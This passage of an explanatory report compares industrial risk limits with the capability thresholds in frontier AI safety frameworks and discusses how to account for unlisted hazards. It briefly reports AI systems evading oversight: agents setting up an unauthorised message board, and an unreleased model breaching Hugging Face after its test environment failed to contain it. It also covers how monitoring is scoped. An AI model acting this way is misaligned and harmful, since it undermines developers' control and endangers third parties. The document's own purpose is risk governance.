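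Monitoring is more likely to catch an unlisted hazard if it looks for broken assumptions as well as known attacks. At OpenAI, for example, an alarm for any message between agents could have revealed the unauthorised message board before anyone knew what the agents were planning. The developer should decide in advance which events would withdraw the case:

| Event | What it undermines |
|---|---|
| A serious incident or near miss by a route not on the list | The completeness claim |
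| The model passes a test it previously failed, after better prompting or further training | The claim that it lacks the ability |
| Copies that should be isolated communicate with each other | The claim that the tests matched real use |
| An attack using the model goes unnoticed for weeks | The claim that monitoring would detect it in time |

A near miss should count even if nobody was hurt, because it shows that the search for hazards was incomplete. The developer also has to say what happens next, for example that the model goes offline until outside reviewers accept a revised case. Because the developer's executives would lose money by shutting the model down, Barrett and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could oversee that decision.

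## Probability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Judging a safety case requires deciding what "safe enough" means. Regulators in older industries often use a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a stated level of harm, such as the imaginary plant's 1 in 10,000 a year. AI developers set their limits in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has committed to further safeguards or a halt.

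### Where industrial limits come from

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power. Under one of them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. By the NRC's figures that risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows about 5 in 10 million. A parallel goal covers cancer. Engineers usually check plants against a simpler benchmark of less than 1 core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The goals leave out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its risk. A plant doesn't have to meet the goals to get a licence.

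Civil aviation's limit is much narrower. Makers of large aircraft have to show that each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft has a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. According to European guidance, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most 1 such accident in 10 million hours. They then divided that rate by 100 because they assumed, arbitrarily by their own admission, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. The limit therefore depends on a guess about the number of hazards. An aircraft with 400 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would crash from system failures four times as often as the regulators intended.

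In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. The first figure is roughly the death rate in the most dangerous established jobs. The agency considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making every safety improvement unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year, based on a study of the risk from industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames.

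Regulators could base risk limits for plants and aircraft on existing death rates. Showing that a particular plant or aircraft meets its limit still takes analysis and testing. AI developers could adopt the same limits, but they have no comparable accident record to check themselves against.

### What AI developers limit

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies and identifies capability thresholds as one of the elements they share. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the lower High threshold, it can release a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. ailabwatch's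 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard would sound right for any level of danger, so it doesn't settle how much assurance is enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar thresholds and requires safeguards to bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". It acknowledges that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The equivalent standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a "strong argument". For instance, once AI can help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue strongly that such users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", as a risk threshold would.

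Some developers set numerical limits on how a model behaves in tests. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of Grok, required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This rate is easy to measure, but it isn't a probability of harm. If a model answers exactly 1 in 20 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 different queries has a 64% chance of at least one answer. Whether anyone dies as a result depends on who is asking and what they can do with the answer.

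| Kind of limit | Example | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Can exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself | What the model can do |
| Rate of behaviour | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | How often the model does something in tests |
| Verbal risk level | Safeguards reduce the risk to "an acceptable level" | Whether the people deciding find the risk acceptable |
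| Probability of harm | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of 1,000 deaths | How likely the harm is from every cause the limit covers |

None of these four companies limits the probability of harm in the sense used in the last row. OpenAI comes closest in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework states that OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from three kinds of risk and applies "appropriate safety margins", but it gives no figure for the permitted probability or the margin.

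OpenAI would also have to decide which harm the number refers to. In its *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be much stricter under the second definition.

### How the thresholds treat unlisted hazards

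Google DeepMind derives its most serious thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. If a model reaches none of its thresholds, the company considers the risk acceptable, because the model shouldn't have the abilities those paths require. This assumes that the risk of severe harm by any other path is negligible, which is the completeness claim from the discussion of safety cases. Google DeepMind does commit to looking for further areas of risk and updating the framework when it finds them.

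OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that somebody can identify a causal path to the harm, so a hazard that nobody has thought of can't qualify. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to a framework that covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI partly answers this objection with a second list of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, but somebody must name those dangers too.

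The list of hazards also depends on who writes it, not just on what the models can do. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* because the risk didn't fit the criteria, and chose to handle it through other policies. Its later governance framework includes "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the EU's rules require every signatory to assess.

### The EU Code and California's SB 53

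Companies can use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, using sources such as incident records, information about similar models and forecasts. For each risk, they develop scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

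Under the Code, a company can express its risk estimate as a number, a label such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". Next, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and may add risk estimates to them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories then base go/no-go decisions on whether they deem the risks acceptable. The Code therefore requires companies to consider probability but doesn't require them to set a limit on it.

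The Code's rule on safety margins bears more directly on unlisted hazards. A company has to allow for possible errors in its assessment, and the Code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example of what to consider. The margin ratio for rockets, *m* (the omitted risk divided by the known risk), is based on the same kind of evidence. However, the Code doesn't specify how large a margin should be, and a company could allow for weak tests of a listed danger while adding nothing for a danger missing from the list.

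California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is more restrictive about which risks it covers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve one of a few routes: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The duty to assess and manage risk therefore excludes unforeseeable risks and foreseeable ones that take any other route. Mass manipulation by human users, for example, is on the EU's list but not on California's.

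SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, even if no one foresaw how it would happen. It also requires them to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it sets no maximum probability of harm.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Some capability thresholds still require estimates of probability. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company considers this threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and automation of the research is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

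Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This has a clear advantage over waiting for proof, since a company that waits until progress has doubled will be preparing its safeguards while new abilities arrive twice as fast.

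But the policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be for the company to "expect" it. If one executive puts the chance at 40% and another at 60%, they may disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold, even after seeing the same evidence. If they stated their probabilities, they could at least see how much their estimates differ.

Even a threshold about present abilities can require such a judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

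### The case for a probability limit

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that people care about a model's capabilities because of the harm they might lead to, so it's more principled to limit the harm. But they recognised that risk is harder to assess reliably than capabilities, so they recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators would ultimately have more legitimate authority than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

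Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model enables a devastating cyberattack. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, and its safeguards miss 1% of them. The expected number of devastating attacks is then

20 × 0.01 × (chance that an attempt succeeds once it gets past the safeguards)

To stay under the limit, that last chance must be below 1 in 2,000. The company can look for the level of ability at which the chance would exceed this and set its capability threshold there. If its safeguards missed 10% of attempts, the threshold would have to be where the chance is 1 in 20,000. A company that chooses a threshold without this calculation hasn't shown why one combination of ability and safeguards is acceptable and another isn't.

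*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, develops this into a general procedure. A company first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then pairs each warning sign, such as a test score, with the strength of safeguards that would keep the risk within that tolerance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept, and suggests classifying AI systems by their expected harm.

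### The case against

The calculation covers one route to harm, and every number in it is a guess. Safety engineers who assessed the same industrial plants have differed by factors of more than 1,000, even though they had much better data. If a company's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a result of 1 in 20,000 could mean a true risk anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 million, which gives the company very little basis for saying that the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

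*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Even if they adopted a strict limit, they would be comparing it with the sum of the risks on an arbitrary list.

A company that estimates its own risk also has an incentive to find a low number. It can halve its estimate by assuming 10 serious attempts a year instead of 20, and outsiders will struggle to prove it wrong. It can manipulate capability tests too, but an outside laboratory with access to the model can repeat them.

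These objections are strong reasons not to base release decisions on a calculated probability. They are weaker against Koessler and colleagues' proposal, in which companies use the probability to explain how they set a capability threshold. A company that keeps its assumptions private loses most of the benefit of explaining the threshold this way, because nobody else can check whether it follows from the risk limit.

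### Three meanings of "below 1 in 10,000"

Suppose a developer promises to keep the annual chance of its models causing an incident with 1,000 deaths below 10 in 100,000. Its analysts estimate the risk as 3 in 100,000 from cyberattacks, 2 from biological weapons and 1 from loss of control, for a listed total of 6. Whether the developer has kept its promise depends on which hazards the limit covers.

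| What the limit covers | Test, in 100,000 a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards only | Listed total below 10 | Met, at 6 |
| Listed hazards plus a margin, with *m* = 4 | Listed total below 2 | Broken, with an estimated total of 30 |
| All sources | Listed total plus *u* below 10 | Met only if *u* is below 4 |

If the limit covers only listed hazards, the company can check it without estimating the risk from any others. But most people who hear the promise will think it covers the chance of 1,000 deaths from any cause, and the company would have said nothing about that.

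With a margin ratio of 4, the rule from the rocket studies cuts the allowance for listed hazards to a fifth of the limit, or 1 in 50,000. The rule is definite enough for an outsider to apply, and it leaves some room for what the analysts missed. Its accuracy depends entirely on whether 4 is about the right ratio.

A limit on risk from all sources matches what the public cares about, but the company must then defend a figure for *u*, the risk from unlisted hazards. An overall forecast doesn't provide that figure for a single company. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard covers all AI systems together, and a disaster that kills far more than 1,000 people.

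The choice also affects how hard the company will look for hazards. Suppose a review finds a fourth danger with a risk of 1 in 100,000. If only listed hazards count, the total rises from 6 to 7 in 100,000. With a fixed margin ratio of 4, the estimated total rises from 30 to 35 in 100,000, an increase of five times the newly found risk. If the limit covers all sources and the company had already allowed for the danger in *u*, the discovery only moves 1 in 100,000 from *u* to the list, and the total doesn't change. A regulator who uses a margin should therefore be willing to lower the ratio for a company that can show it searches well.

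A commitment to a probability threshold must also specify what the threshold applies to, such as each model or the whole company. If it applies to each model, a company that runs four models is allowed four times the risk. If ten developers each run the permitted risk for ten years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident of the kind the threshold covers is about 1%.

Some frameworks also let a company consider only the risk it adds. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This may be true of each company separately. Suppose ten companies offer models that are equally useful to attackers, and the total risk is 50 in 100,000. If one withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, so each company could claim to add almost nothing even though the total risk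 remained 50 in 100,000. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

### Whether a margin from rockets fits AI

Benjamin and colleagues' ratio of 4 was for hurried work on new technology where safety isn't the top priority, which describes much of the AI industry. Their ratio for extreme time pressure, up to 9, would reduce the allowance for listed hazards to 1 in 100,000. The similarity between these conditions and the AI industry's is a reason to take a large margin seriously, but there are several reasons to doubt the ratios themselves.

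Rockets became safer as engineers kept flying the same basic design and fixed the causes of its failures, but AI companies replace their models within months. Suppose the ratio for a new model starts at 4 and halves with every six months of use. After three years it would be about 0.06, and the company could use almost the whole limit for listed hazards. But if the company replaces the model every six months and the ratio restarts at 4 each time, it never falls below 2.

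Starting again at 4 may be too pessimistic. The Delta rocket started with almost no omitted risk because of lessons learned from its predecessor, Thor. A modest update to an AI model may similarly benefit from what the company learned about the old one, including better monitoring and safer test environments. The comparison doesn't hold when the new model can do things the old one couldn't, such as break into computers, because Delta launched satellites just as Thor had.

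It is also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI system. Benjamin and colleagues would drop the margin after at least 125 uses if the risk had levelled off. A popular chatbot has more than 125 conversations in its first second, but those conversations are very little evidence of what it would do for a skilled terrorist, or in a test with thousands of other agents.

Anyone who sets the margin as a multiple of the known risk assumes that measures against one danger also help against others. But criminals, unlike a rocket's hidden weaknesses, respond to these measures, and those who can no longer misuse a model in a familiar way will look for an unfamiliar one. If a company blocks every listed route, the known risk falls towards zero and the margin falls with it, even as attackers turn to unlisted routes. A fixed minimum for *u* would keep the margin from vanishing, but somebody would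 have to choose it.

AI companies could begin to measure their own ratio of incidents caused by unlisted hazards to incidents caused by listed ones. Suppose a company keeps a dated hazard list and records ten serious near misses over two years, six of them caused by hazards that weren't on the list at the time. Its ratio for near misses would be 6 to 4, or 1.5. With only ten cases, the true ratio could be much higher or lower, and near misses may have different causes from disasters. The ratio would still be evidence about AI, and regulators could pool the data across companies.

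### Acting on ability without a probability

A company can also choose rules that depend less on an estimate of total risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had acted more than three weeks earlier without estimating the probability of an attack, because its policy was to take precautions unless it could rule out the ability.

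An attack the same summer showed the limits of such a trigger. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a different unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face in July. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, its highest risk level, so the model behind the attack had not received that designation. The attack depended on both the model's abilities and a test environment that failed to contain it.

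Capability triggers need margins too, because a model can pass a threshold between tests. If the dangerous level is a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months, it has to treat 65 as a warning. If scores rise twice as fast, it has to lower the warning to 50 or test twice as often. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for this purpose and may adjust them when the rate of progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. But setting the right margin requires a forecast of progress. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict with its methods whether its tests provided the sixfold buffer in computing power that its policy then called for.

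### Staged release and reassessment

Giving a few people access to a model before its wider release limits the harm from an unlisted hazard and gives the company a chance to find it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The early stages also need serious protection, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any customer had used the model. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to show that its safeguards against misuse are adequate before external release, but not before internal use. That makes sense for misuse by customers, but models can also cause harm while still inside the company. For misalignment risks, the framework extends the requirement to high-risk internal uses.

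A surprise should also trigger a new assessment. Companies that sign the EU Code must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a risk may be unacceptable. This includes incidents with similar models, so an accident at one company can require its competitors to check their own assumptions. OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification, but the company still has to recognise unforeseen conditions when they occur.

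After the Hugging Face attack, such a review led OpenAI to extend its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that monitoring had concentrated on the work OpenAI considered most dangerous and had left out some runs in which models used tools. For models at or above a certain level of ability, OpenAI then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involved tools. It estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Because the old coverage followed a ranking of known dangers, monitoring every such run protects better against dangers that analysts ranked too low or never listed.

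### Limiting the rate of change

If new abilities bring new hazards, a developer can reduce the unlisted risk, *u*, by adding abilities more slowly. Suppose each year's models add 3 in 100,000 of unlisted risk, and testing and repairs then remove half of the accumulated amount. The year-end value of *u* settles at 3 in 100,000. If the developer adds hazards twice as fast and still removes half, *u* settles at 6 in 100,000. For the developer with a listed total of 6 and a limit of 10, the faster pace would raise total risk from 9 to 12 and break its promise. The developer could choose a safe pace without knowing what the unlisted hazards were, but it would need these figures.

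Faster progress could also help with repairs. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would let its safeguards improve along with its models' abilities. In the example, if better tools removed three quarters of the unlisted risk each year, *u* would settle at 2 even at the faster pace. But the company can't count on this, because a model good at finding software flaws may be no better than its developers at noticing a new kind of accident.

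The current thresholds for the speed of AI progress don't cap it. Anthropic's threshold calls for stronger safeguards and more outside review when the pace of progress doubles. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months, but the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

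A company that slows down alone may have little effect on the total risk if its competitors keep going. Anthropic gave this reason for changing its policy in February 2026. It had committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now treats its strictest safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and commits to delaying its own work to meet them only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.
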